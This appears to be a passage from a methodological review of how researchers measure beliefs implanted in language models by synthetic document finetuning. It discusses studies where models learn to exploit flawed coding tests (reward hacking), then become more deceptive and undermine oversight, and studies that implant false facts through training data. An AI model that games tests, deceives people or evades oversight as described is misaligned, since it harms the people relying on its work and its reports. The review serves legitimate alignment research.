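Narrow finetuning leaves traces outside the probe too. One false fact was that the drug Relyvrio had done very well in trials and won unanimous approval. A model trained on it might mention Relyvrio when someone asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. When told they had recently been finetuned on false information and asked what it was, models sometimes named the implanted topic. They did so about as often when told the information was true, so their answers seem to reflect the topic's prominence rather than its falsehood. In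 a small model, the average difference between activations before and after training revealed the implanted topic even on unrelated web pages.

Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data and starting each generated document with a fixed marker greatly reduced these effects but didn't remove them. Prominence is therefore another rival construct. A model that mentions 450°F at every opportunity will also mention it in a task about ovens, whether or not it believes the figure.

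### Inverse-cube gravity

Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts their gravitational attraction to a quarter under the real law and to an eighth under the implanted one. The SDF model used the implanted law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

One explanation is that at least one of the tests isn't measuring belief. The model may have learned a formula to use in exercises, much as a student learns an answer for an exam. The request for criticism is also suspect, because it presented the text as the work of another model "with some false beliefs" and called for the model to identify what was wrong. Given the same request, the model trained on the Kansas fact kept the false result but made a confused objection to a detail about an abortion ban, as if it had to find some fault. A control would use the same request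 with a text that states the real law. If the model rejected both laws equally often, the test would be measuring compliance with the request, but if it rejected only the inverse-cube law, it would be drawing on knowledge that the law is false.

The model might instead partly believe the law. As with the hidden number in Smolin and Wilder's study, each test may require a different strength of belief. Suppose a model uses a claim to solve a problem if its belief is above 0.3, but defends the claim against criticism only if its belief is above 0.7. It would use the gravity law but not defend it if its belief in the law were 0.5, and it would both use and defend the cake fact if its belief in that were 0.8. If this explanation is right, the model should use every fact it defends. Researchers can look for exceptions among the 24 facts, using enough repetitions to rule out chance. The results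 for paraphrased documents also fit this explanation if applying a fact requires stronger belief than stating it.

If there are such exceptions, the tests measure more than one construct. A model might use some claims without endorsing them on reflection, and endorse others that it never uses. Use and endorsement would then need separate scores, because an average would hide the difference between them, which matters for predicting what the model will do. Bratman's concept of acceptance might describe the claims a model uses but doesn't endorse better than belief does.

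The gravity result alone doesn't show which of these explanations is correct, but it does rule out the unqualified claim that the model believes gravity follows an inverse-cube law. On the interpretationist view, needing one belief to explain the model's calculations and another to explain its criticism counts against that claim. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the model uses the law in physics problems. A study that requires a fact the model definitely believes should use a different fact.

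### One judge and the missing answers

Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether the model's answers fitted the implanted fact or the true one, so most of the behavioural tests share a scoring method. If the judge tends to count any mention of the implanted fact as use of it, the scores for tasks, indirect questions and estimates will rise together.

In one published example, the implanted fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. Three models were asked to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The prompted model cited the supposed discovery and estimated $23 million, the directly edited model didn't mention it and estimated $23.4 million, and the SDF model cited it and estimated $66 million. The prompted model's wording suggests that it used the fact, but its estimate was almost the same as that of the edited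 model. These are single answers, and estimates vary anyway. Comparing the estimates over many repetitions would show whether the fact affects the calculation, and would not need a judge.

Slocum and colleagues also drop answers that the judge finds ambiguous. If 45 of 100 answers follow the implanted fact, 5 follow the true one and 50 are ambiguous, the score is 90 per cent rather than 45. The judge is told to mark an answer as ambiguous if it contains substantial elements of both versions, so dropping these answers removes some of the best evidence of partial belief.

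Dropping refusals can also make an implant look less effective than it was. On events after the training data ends, the finetuned model declined to answer about 20 per cent of direct questions and the original about 50 per cent. If each model were asked 100 questions, and 72 of the finetuned model's 80 answers and 35 of the original's 50 followed the false version, the scores would be 90 and 70 per cent, a gap of 20 points. As shares of all 100 questions, they would be 72 and 35 per cent, a gap of 37 points. Reporting ambiguous answers and refusals separately would avoid both problems.

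### How a researcher knows that the implant worked

Smith and colleagues wanted to test deception detectors and at first hoped that finetuning would give them models with known beliefs. They concluded that it doesn't, because checking whether an implant worked requires essentially the same methods as checking whether any model has a belief. Suppose a researcher implants 24 facts, keeps the 16 that the model endorses when asked, and then finds that all 16 score high on her new questionnaire. She has shown that two sets of questions agree. This is convergent evidence with substantial shared method variance, and it is much weaker than a known-groups result.

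The objection is right about belief, but the researcher does know the training history for certain, and she can use it to build a better comparison. For each fact, she could train two copies of the model on contrasting sets of documents, tossing a coin to decide which copy gets which set. For the cake fact, one set would be about baking cakes at 450 degrees, and the other would have equally many documents, in the same style, about baking them at 350 degrees. Topic and style would be the same for both copies, so neither could explain a difference in their scores. She would predict the direction of the difference beforehand and report the results for all 24 facts, including the failed implants.

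This design still wouldn't separate belief from a learned response or from the plausibility that training creates. To separate them, a researcher needs tests other than the one she used to confirm the implant. She could confirm the implant through the model's actions in tasks and then validate a probe, or predict how the model will respond to later training.

Knowing how a model was trained can also mislead researchers about what it believes. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened only the egregious implants. But when they trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend the fact was true, the belief didn't persist once they removed the instructions. A researcher who saw only that both sets of training text were labelled false would have predicted the same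 result for both.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

SDF needs a new round of training for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train Qwen3-8B to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the tag, and tested it on facts it hadn't seen in training.

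Their main score, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. On indirect questions and estimates, the trained model came close to models given SDF on the particular fact, except for events after the training data ends. It did less well when challenged. Counting any mention of the source as a failure is debatable, since people also believe things they remember reading somewhere, but it excludes compliance that a simpler score would count as belief. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the fact in about 90 per cent of responses, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20 per cent.

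Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates the model's middle-layer activations into the words they make more likely. They counted how many of the top ten words at each position meant something like "false" or "mistaken".

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| SDF on a single fact | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
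| SDF on a single fact | False facts it was not trained on | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |

The SDF rows are a good known-groups result, because the same models flag other false facts but not the ones implanted in them. The last two rows are less convincing, because part of the low reading comes from the trained models flagging falsehoods in the prompt less in general. When the researchers put other false statements in the prompt without the tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones.

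SDF on a single fact can also make a model more credulous in general. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.008, while the SDF models gave it 0.343. Confidence in real things hardly changed. A known-groups study should therefore include false claims that nobody implanted. If the trained copy's scores rise on those too, the increase on the implanted claim is not entirely due to belief in that claim.

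Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt in its answer or reasoning. After this training, the model still asserted the fact after two rebuttals in 55 per cent of conversations, against 47 per cent before this stage and 0.6 per cent for the original model. It also gave up facts with more falsity words more often (a rank correlation of −0.37). Before the training, the two measures were unrelated (0.03), so the evidence that they converge is mixed.

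The researchers caution that the reward may have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without changing how much it believed the fact. One of their failed runs shows how poorly the score can reflect belief after such training. The model almost completely stopped reasoning before it answered, and its belief rate reached a perfect 1.0.

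## A prediction from belief scores that failed

A model's beliefs should affect what it learns from new experience, so a researcher can check an implanted belief by training the model further. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to implant the belief that exploiting flawed tests is acceptable, measured the belief with evaluations adapted from Slocum and colleagues, and then trained the model to exploit flawed tests. If the model held this belief, it should have stayed well behaved in other respects, but it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents.

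### The forecast and its premises

Companies often use reinforcement learning to train models to write code. A program tests and scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the tests are faulty, a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem. Models that learn this sometimes also begin to deceive people or help with harmful plans in situations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

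MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that a few words in the training prompt describing exploitation of the tests as acceptable could prevent the model from becoming misaligned in general, although it still learned to exploit the tests. This technique, inoculation prompting, works only if the developer controls the later training. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether a belief implanted beforehand could replace the prompt.

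Their forecast depends on four premises:

1. The belief scores are right that the model believes exploitation is acceptable.
2. The belief is strong enough to outweigh what the model learned earlier.
3. The prompt protects a model because the model takes exploitation to be acceptable, so a belief with that content would protect it too.
4. The documents have no other effect that makes the model more misaligned.

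### Belief scores before the later training

Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 documents, including an invented magazine essay dated 2035 on how the AI industry came to value systems that find loopholes. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones.

They then measured the belief in four ways. They asked direct questions, set tasks in which the belief was only indirectly relevant, and challenged the model's answers with warnings, self-criticism and debate. They also showed the model solutions that exploited the tests and asked whether it approved. The document-trained model scored clearly higher than the original on all four. On most of the belief tests, the researchers counted ambiguous answers in the total instead of dropping them, which avoided one source of inflated scores in the earlier study.

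On average, the document-trained model scored higher on approval of exploitation than the original model did with one of the inoculation prompts. If the protection came from approval, training on the documents should have protected the model at least as well as that prompt did.

### The outcome and the positive control

The later training used 103 coding problems with faulty tests. Jose and Stastny ran it four times on the document-trained model and five times on the original, and by the end both models exploited the tests nearly every time. To measure misalignment, they averaged ten scores for behaviour in simulated situations where a model could deceive, cause harm or undermine oversight.

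Final scores were between 0.25 and 0.36 for the original model's runs and between 0.37 and 0.55 for the document-trained model's runs. Runs with an inoculation prompt scored about as low as models that had never learned to exploit tests. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and the actual division gave the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008, the lowest possible with nine runs. But the four document-trained runs all started from the same model, so we can't tell from them how much the result depends on that set of documents.

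Some of the gap existed before reinforcement learning. Training on the documents alone raised one of the ten scores from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds about 0.09 to the average. On the other nine scores, the document-trained model's average rose from 0.298 to 0.432 during reinforcement learning, while the original model's rose from 0.265 to 0.298, an increase about a quarter as large. Reinforcement learning on the same problems with repaired tests raised the document-trained model's average only to 0.334, so most of its increase came from learning to exploit the unrepaired tests.

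The document-trained model also learned to exploit the tests sooner, so it had more practice exploiting them. That practice is unlikely to explain the result, because this kind of training hardly changes a model once it succeeds on every attempt, and misalignment stayed flat from that point on.

For a positive control, Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 19,000 documents saying that AI systems that exploit loopholes are consequentialists, meaning they judge actions by their results. Using reinforcement learning to teach the original model to exploit tests had little effect on how often it gave consequentialist reasons in ethical dilemmas. The model gave such reasons much more often after training on the documents and the same reinforcement learning, but not after training on the documents alone. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't simply erase what documents teach. Jose and Stastny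 report that the model appeared to have adopted the intended belief in both experiments, so its apparent belief did not predict which forecast would succeed.

### Why the failure does not identify the false premise

If four premises together imply a result and the result doesn't occur, at least one premise is false, but logic alone doesn't show which. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that when a prediction fails, "any link in the chain may be wrong". Meehl (2003) later wrote this as a formula in which a theory predicts an observation only when combined with auxiliary theories and other conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses the term "holist underdetermination" for cases like this, where nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation.

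A failed prediction counts more strongly against a belief measure when the other premises behind the prediction are better supported. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the belief score is right and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that the other three premises all hold, and that the prediction fails whenever any premise is false. After the failure, her confidence in the score should fall from 60 to 43 per cent. If she had been 98 per cent sure that the other three premises all held, it should fall to 3 per cent.

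The smaller drop, to 43 per cent, fits this case better, because researchers understand little about how the effects of narrow training spread and can't be almost certain of the other premises. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. A forecast about how to prevent it therefore can't decisively test a belief score.

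### Competing explanations and how to test them

The model may have learned to speak well of exploitation without believing that it is acceptable. Jose and Stastny favour something like this explanation, suggesting that a model's expressed attitude is easier to change than its underlying associations. This possibility is hard to rule out with their questions. One is whether a standards body has published a standard for finding loopholes in AI systems, and another is which certificates an engineer should get. A model could answer both from its knowledge of the invented world, just as a person can know that an industry approves of a practice and still think it wrong.

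The model may instead have acquired a different belief from the one the forecast depended on. In the magazine essay, good systems find loopholes and report them, whereas the later training rewarded exploitation whether or not the model reported it. A model that believed the essay could therefore still regard its own behaviour as cheating. It did judge solutions that exploited loopholes more favourably than the original model did, but it may still have judged them negatively.

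To test whether the model's approval affects only what it says, a researcher could give it ordinary programming work in which it comes across an exploited test and nobody asks its opinion. If it repairs or reports the exploit as often as the original model does, that would suggest the approval doesn't affect its actions. If new documents that excuse unreported exploitation did protect the model, it probably learned the wrong belief from the first set.

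The belief may instead be real but weaker than an older association between exploiting tests and bad behaviour. The documents contained about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while a model's original training uses hundreds of billions or trillions. This explanation fits the positive control, where the documents had no strong older association to overcome. It predicts that more documents would give more protection, and that a similar belief about an invented behaviour with no bad reputation would protect the model fully. But weakness alone can't explain why misalignment increased so much more than in the original model, because a belief too weak to help should leave the usual increase unchanged or slightly reduce it.

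The assumed link between belief and later behaviour may also be wrong. In one of the two inoculation prompts, the model is told only that the goal is to make the grading script pass, not that exploitation is acceptable, so it may have learned to follow an unusual instruction. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even irrelevant training prompts sometimes stopped bad behaviour from spreading. They think the model partly ties what it learns to the training prompt and behaves differently when that prompt is absent. An implanted belief can't protect a model in this way, because it is present in both training and testing. A tie to the training prompt can't be the whole explanation here, since the runs without inoculation also had a fixed training prompt, which described the exploits.

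*Conditional misalignment* reports that after inoculation prompting, misalignment can return when a prompt contains cues from the training data. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, the prompt worked, and it still reduced misalignment in the document-trained model, although one version was unreliable. The prompt must therefore have supplied something the implanted belief did not. If an irrelevant sentence of the same length protected the model equally well, that would be strong evidence against the assumed link.

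A message may also affect a model differently in a prompt than in training. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, wrote documents that reported false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic sprint, and surrounded the claims with warnings that they were false. A model given the documents in its prompt endorsed the claims in 15.3 per cent of its answers, while a model trained on them did so in 88.6 per cent. Success with a prompt is therefore weak evidence that training on documents with the same message will succeed.

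Finally, Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents had the side effect of strengthening the association between exploiting tests and misalignment, which would explain the larger increase. Documents that deny the connection still mention the two together thousands of times. However, repeated mention doesn't always have this effect. Mayne and colleagues found that models mostly learned a denial correctly when it was in the same sentence as the claim. Side effects can also extend to unrelated beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes a small model in which SDF changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same.

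Jose and Stastny tried to remove the misalignment that was present before reinforcement learning by diluting the documents with more ordinary text. The misalignment rose slightly instead, even when only 1 per cent of the mixture, or about 1,500 documents, concerned exploitation. A better control would be a third set of documents that discuss exploiting tests at the same length but take no position on it. If a model trained on these became just as misaligned after learning to exploit tests, the topic rather than the belief would be responsible.

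The training recipe could also explain the failed prediction. Jose and Stastny began each document with a fixed marker. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) omits this marker on the grounds that models trained with it partly suppress the implanted facts when the marker is absent. Repeating the experiment without the marker would be a simple check, though belief scores rose even with it.

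### How implanted material survives later training

Other experiments can help assess whether an older association outweighed the belief. Jose and Stastny describe one from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li and colleagues, 2026), in which documents linked normally unrelated traits, such as certain cheese preferences and pro-American values. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (2026) studied a broader tendency. They trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well, and another on the same number about systems that behave badly. A third copy received no such documents. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

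| Experiment | What the documents taught | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A link between two unrelated traits | One of the two traits | The other trait also appeared |
| Jose and Stastny, positive control | Systems that exploit loopholes are consequentialists | Exploiting tests | More consequentialist reasons |
| Jose and Stastny, main experiment | Exploiting tests is acceptable | Exploiting tests | No protection, and more misalignment |
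| Korbak and colleagues | AI systems behave well, or badly | Reasoning tasks | The expected difference on questions close to the documents, but no consistent difference elsewhere |

The amount of text doesn't explain this pattern. The positive control had a clear effect with about 59 million tokens, while Korbak and colleagues saw the effect fade after using about 340 million. Both successful experiments created a new link and then trained the model on one side of it. Korbak and colleagues' later training had no such connection to the documents, so the implanted tendency had to last without reinforcement and apply to unfamiliar situations.

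These results are compatible with a strong older association. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the source of the documents that Korbak and colleagues used, suggests that tendencies acquired early may be hard to overwrite. But Korbak and colleagues also found that in conversations, both kinds of document left the model at least as well aligned as no documents at all. On one benchmark, the stories of bad behaviour produced the better-behaved model. Korbak and colleagues suggest that both kinds made alignment more prominent, which would be an effect of the topic rather than of a belief about how AI systems behave. With only one training run per condition, small differences between the models could also be due to chance.

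Their results suggest another reason for the failed forecast. Jose and Stastny's belief questions stayed fairly close to the content of the documents, while their misalignment tests covered very different situations. An implanted attitude could be real in situations like those in the documents and have little influence elsewhere. To test this, a researcher could write belief questions that vary in how closely they resemble the documents and see whether approval of exploitation fades as the resemblance decreases.

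After a failed prediction, Cronbach and Meehl suggest, among other revisions, splitting the construct in two. Here, the two parts could be claims that a model endorses and claims that shape what it learns. Cronbach and Meehl advise anyone who wants to use the test for decisions to treat the negative result as a stop sign until new data support the split. A company therefore shouldn't rely on a high belief score after SDF as evidence that later training will be safe.

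## Questionnaires written for models: reliability and behaviour

Jose and Stastny tailored their belief questions to one experiment on one model. A standard questionnaire gives every model the same items, so researchers can study its scores more thoroughly before anyone relies on them. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one such questionnaire, the Schema Coherence Inventory, which scores six beliefs about the self.

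The inventory follows Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. In this theory, a single core belief, such as "I am incapable", shapes what people notice, how they react to events and explain them, and whether they try. The inventory covers three negative beliefs (worthless, unlovable, incapable) and their opposites (worthy, lovable, capable). It has 96 everyday situations, twelve for each of eight levels of the theory, which range from general statements about oneself to coping, memory and explanations of events. Each situation has six first-person replies, one for each belief.

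A person picks the reply that is most like them. A model writes nothing. Wu and colleagues calculate how probable the model finds each reply, and count the reply with the highest score as its choice:

score = (1/n) Σ log p(tokenₜ | situation, question and earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens in the reply. Without the division by n, short replies would tend to score higher. Suppose one reply has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and another has two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The longer reply is less probable as a whole (0.01 against 0.02), but it has the higher score (−1.53 against −1.96).

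### What clinicians and human respondents can show

| Kind of evidence | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Nine clinically trained raters who couldn't see the key | They matched 79.5% of replies to the intended belief (guessing would give 16.7%) |
| Reliability | 515 adults | 0.91 for the number of negative replies |
| Convergent | The same adults | The number of negative replies correlated with self-esteem (−0.56), loneliness (0.49), self-efficacy (−0.39) and depressive symptoms (0.51) |
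| Discriminant | The same adults | Choices of a negative belief at one level predicted the same belief at other levels hardly better than another negative belief (a difference in correlation of 0.01) |
| Known groups | Ten models, each trained on one belief at a time | Choices of the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points at levels outside the training |
| Predictive | Five sets of trained models | "Incapable" versions gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times the probability that "capable" versions did, on questions both could answer |

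The raters' judgements are good evidence that the replies express the intended beliefs, although the raters were judging sentences and not models. Fewer than 1 per cent of their judgements confused a belief with its opposite, and nearly all their errors mistook one domain for another, such as worth for connection.

The human results give little evidence so far that the inventory can tell a person who feels worthless from one who feels unlovable. The reliability and the correlations with other scales all concern the total number of negative replies. Someone with a generally gloomy outlook would choose many of those replies and also score low on self-esteem and high on loneliness. The inventory separated the positive beliefs somewhat better, with a difference in correlation of 0.13. Patients might show a clearer separation between negative beliefs, because few people in this non-clinical sample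 may hold one strong negative belief.

Better human data wouldn't validate the score for models. The correlation with self-esteem depends on how people differ, and whatever causes those differences may have no counterpart in a model. The adults also followed a different procedure, choosing replies on a 48-item Chinese form. A model could also reproduce human correlations because it has learned which sentences people tend to write together. Human data are mainly useful for exposing bad items. If people with low self-esteem avoided the "worthless" replies, for example, there would be no point in trying those replies on a model.

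Before any training, the ten models showed no consistent beliefs. Each model's most-chosen belief came first at no more than three of the five levels that Wu and colleagues analysed, and in six models it changed with the system prompt. Ordinary models may have no such beliefs about themselves. Almost all the evidence that the inventory measures anything in models therefore comes from models that researchers trained to have a belief.

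### Beliefs put in by training

Wu and colleagues took models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters and trained six copies of each. They trained each copy on about 343 short replies that GPT-4o had written from the standpoint of one belief. The replies were immediate reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. All six copies were given the same situations and the same system prompt, which described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor, so the differences in their scores can't be due to the topics or format.

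The test was whether the trained belief would also appear at levels that the training examples did not cover, such as memory and coping. Averaged over the six beliefs, the share of items on which a model chose the trained belief rose from 16.7 per cent to between 31 and 41 per cent. The share rose at all five levels in all ten models.

Training on "unlovable" is an exception to the pattern. It raised choices of "worthless" by 13.7 points and choices of "unlovable" by only 9.5. The clinicians also confused these two beliefs more than any other negative pair, so the items probably overlap. A high "worthless" score therefore doesn't show which of the two beliefs a model learned.

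Wu and colleagues also found some causal evidence. They measured how training changed a model's activations on the twelve items about immediate thoughts, then added that change to an untrained model's activations. The untrained model's choices at the other levels moved towards the corresponding belief, but at most 30 to 60 per cent as far as training had moved them. This suggests that something common to all the levels affects the scores, as the causal account of validity requires, though this common factor need not be a belief.

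### How far the controls exclude rival constructs

To check whether any training on personal replies would have the same effect, Wu and colleagues trained further copies on emotionally neutral reactions to the same events. The three models they tested always chose a belief more often after training on it than after neutral training. But neutral training alone raised choices of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points, and training on "worthy" added only 5 to 17 more. Much of the rise in "worthy" choices may therefore come from learning to talk like an ordinary person.

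The models could also have been recognizing text from their training. None of the 576 replies appeared word for word in the training material, and 1.7 per cent shared a five-word sequence with it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the third of items least similar to the training text still shifted by 15 points, though the most similar third shifted by 39.

A general shift towards negative or positive replies explains part of the result. After training, Llama 3.1 8B chose a reply with the same sign as the trained belief on 77 per cent of items. If it had divided these choices equally among the three beliefs of that sign, each would have been chosen on about 26 per cent of items, 9 points above the starting level. The trained belief rose by 23 points, so about 14 points of the rise are specific to that belief. Across all ten models, the trained belief made up 46 to 52 per cent of choices of its sign, compared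 with 33 per cent under an even split.

The specific part could still reflect the topic. Training on "incapable" also made "capable" replies more likely relative to other positive ones. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the changes follow Beck's three domains, but a model that had only become more likely to talk about competence would show the same pattern. Topic alone can't explain why the trained belief gained more than its opposite. The effect of the trained belief also remained in nine of the ten models after the researchers statistically controlled for how similar in meaning the replies were to the training text. They added that control after seeing the main comparison, and they call the whole analysis exploratory.

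Another serious possibility is that training makes some sentences more probable in any context. In another check, Wu and colleagues measured how probable each reply was after the request "Say something" and subtracted that from its score. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the shift from about 22 points to 6 and the trained belief's share among replies of its sign to 36 per cent, close to chance. They conclude that the belief is largely independent of the situation. This is consistent with a core belief, but also with a model that has become more likely to write such sentences whatever the question.

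Other methods agreed less well. When two of the models rated themselves on established scales, training moved their scores in a positive or negative direction but didn't separate the three domains. The scale that matched the trained belief changed most for one of the three pairs of beliefs in Qwen3 8B and for none in Llama. When the method was based on likelihoods, as in the inventory, the matching scale changed most for two of the three pairs in both models. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the shared method.

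It is also doubtful that the beliefs are about the self. Wu and colleagues rewrote the inventory to ask about people called Sam and Jordan, and the models' judgements of them changed nearly as much as their judgements of themselves. A model that believed only itself to be incapable should not think the same of Jordan, so the models may instead have learned a general outlook on people.

### "I don't know" to questions the model can answer

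The behavioural tests are the strongest evidence that more than the models' wording changed. Before running each task, Wu and colleagues predicted which pair of opposite beliefs would affect it most. For example, they expected "incapable" models to answer "I don't know" to factual questions more often than "capable" ones.

They tested this by adding "I don't know" to multiple-choice questions and measuring the probability that each model gave it. Without that option, the two versions of a model answered about equally many questions correctly. On questions that both versions of Llama had answered correctly in the first of three training runs, the "incapable" version gave "I don't know" an average probability of 9.8 per cent and the "capable" version 3.1 per cent. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 20.3 and 3.6 per cent. The researchers added this comparison after the main analysis, but it rules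 out a difference in knowledge as the explanation. Copying from the training replies is also an unlikely explanation, because "I don't know" occurred in only 4 of the 343 replies for "incapable" and in 5 of those for "worthless", which had a smaller effect.

The number of successful predictions is less impressive. For most of the study's 17 behavioural measures, the researchers predicted which of three pairs of beliefs would have the largest effect. About a third of these predictions would be right by chance in any one set of models. Three of the five sets were versions of the same Llama model, so chance results would tend to repeat. The predicted pair had the largest effect in all five sets on only four measures: answering "I don't know", stating a need of one's own, stopping after being told an answer was wrong, and deflecting compliments. Wu and colleagues don't count the last one, because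 the training replies often play down good news. Stated confidence and giving up on hard problems changed with negativity in general, and the result for accepting unfair divisions went against the prediction.

The size of the "I don't know" effect is more persuasive. In Qwen3 8B, the probability of that answer differed by 15.8 points between the "incapable" and "capable" versions, but by less than 1 point for either of the other pairs. The effect was less specific in Gemma 4 E4B, where the difference was 11.9 points for the "incapable" and "capable" versions and 7.4 and 6.2 points for the other pairs.

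These results don't show whether the models hold a belief or play a role. When Wu and colleagues described the belief in a prompt instead of training it, they reproduced the effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Training also taught the models to write as an ordinary person with a certain view of themselves would. But the shift in inventory scores persisted under a standard assistant prompt and with no prompt, at 44 to 88 per cent of its original size. If the models are playing a role, they must therefore keep playing it after the prompt that introduced it is gone.

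A further experiment could give points for correct answers and no penalty for wrong ones. A model that doubts its ability but acts to maximise its score should then guess. If the "incapable" version still chose "I don't know" as often, it would probably have learned a way of talking rather than a belief about its ability.

### A reliable questionnaire that fails on behaviour

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, shows that models' answers to a reliable questionnaire can differ from their behaviour. His questionnaire measures traits, not beliefs. Its items describe chatbot habits, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Contreras offers it as a way to study how models describe themselves, and he tests whether those descriptions match what the models do.

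Contreras gave 300 items to 25 models, 30 times each, and put every item in a fresh conversation. A statistical analysis of the answers produced five traits, which he measured with 100 of the items. Internal consistency was at least 0.93 for every trait, and scores from the first and second halves of the runs correlated at 0.965 or more.

He then collected 2,500 answers from the same models to everyday requests. In all, 151 people rated a sample of 300 answers for the five traits, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

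| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Noise in the human ratings would weaken the correlations in the first column even if the questionnaire were perfect. The standard correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. For guardedness (how cautious a model is), the reliabilities were 0.94 for the questionnaire and 0.62 for the human ratings, so the corrected correlation is −0.14/√(0.94 × 0.62), or −0.18. Noise therefore doesn't explain the failure. People could see which models were cautious, but the models' descriptions of themselves didn't match what people saw. Self-reported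 verbosity agreed better with the human ratings, but its correlation with the number of words a model wrote was only 0.12.

The result for responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, suggests a risk in relying on model judges alone. A researcher with only their ratings would have seen a correlation of 0.53 and might have declared the scale valid. Differences in length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the result. The gap between 0.53 and 0.18 is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it comes from one uncorrected test on 25 models, and Contreras treats the finding as suggestive. The risk is probably greatest when judges rate something abstract. They have much less room for error when deciding which of two temperatures an answer recommends.

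Contreras included 60 items in which models say what they would do in a described situation. The models' order on these items was unrelated to their order on the direct statements (average correlation −0.07). This is evidence against the interpretation that the questionnaire measures what models believe about themselves and that those beliefs are false. A low correlation with behaviour wouldn't refute that interpretation, because a model that wrongly believed it was cautious would agree with the cautious items and still behave incautiously. But such a belief should at least appear when the model says what it would do.

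### Questionnaire and test in one conversation

Contreras kept the questionnaire and the everyday requests in separate conversations. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how much this separation matters. They asked 11 models about their intentions for a particular task and then gave them the task, either in the same conversation or in a new one. For each model, they varied the sampling settings and prompts to produce about 54 pairs of questionnaire answers and behaviour.

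| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (giving in to others' opinions) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation, averaged over the tasks, when the conversations were separate.

The questionnaire seems to have changed the models' behaviour. For sycophancy, models gave fairly similar questionnaire answers in the two set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour was uncorrelated between the two (−0.02). The questions presented a policy for the model to evaluate, and models tended to adopt it. A compliant model may endorse whatever policy it reads and then follow it, so its answers and behaviour would agree without any lasting intention.

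This inflation can be large. Suppose a model has no settled tendency to stand by its answers. When asked whether it intends to, it says yes in half of 100 conversations, and in 80 of the 100 it then acts in line with what it said. The correlation between what it says and what it does is 0.6 (80 matches minus 20 mismatches, divided by 100). If the test takes place in a new conversation, where the model can't see what it said, the expected correlation is zero.

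The honesty result largely held because the behaviour was more stable between the two set-ups (0.45). Kocielnik and colleagues call this case provisional and point out that even a correlation across conversations doesn't show that the stated attitude causes the behaviour, since training could shape both.

The wording of the questions also mattered. Scores for broad personality traits hardly predicted behaviour on these three tasks, even within one conversation, with correlations no higher than 0.07. When measuring a belief, it is therefore safer to ask about the proposition that should guide the choice than about a general attitude.

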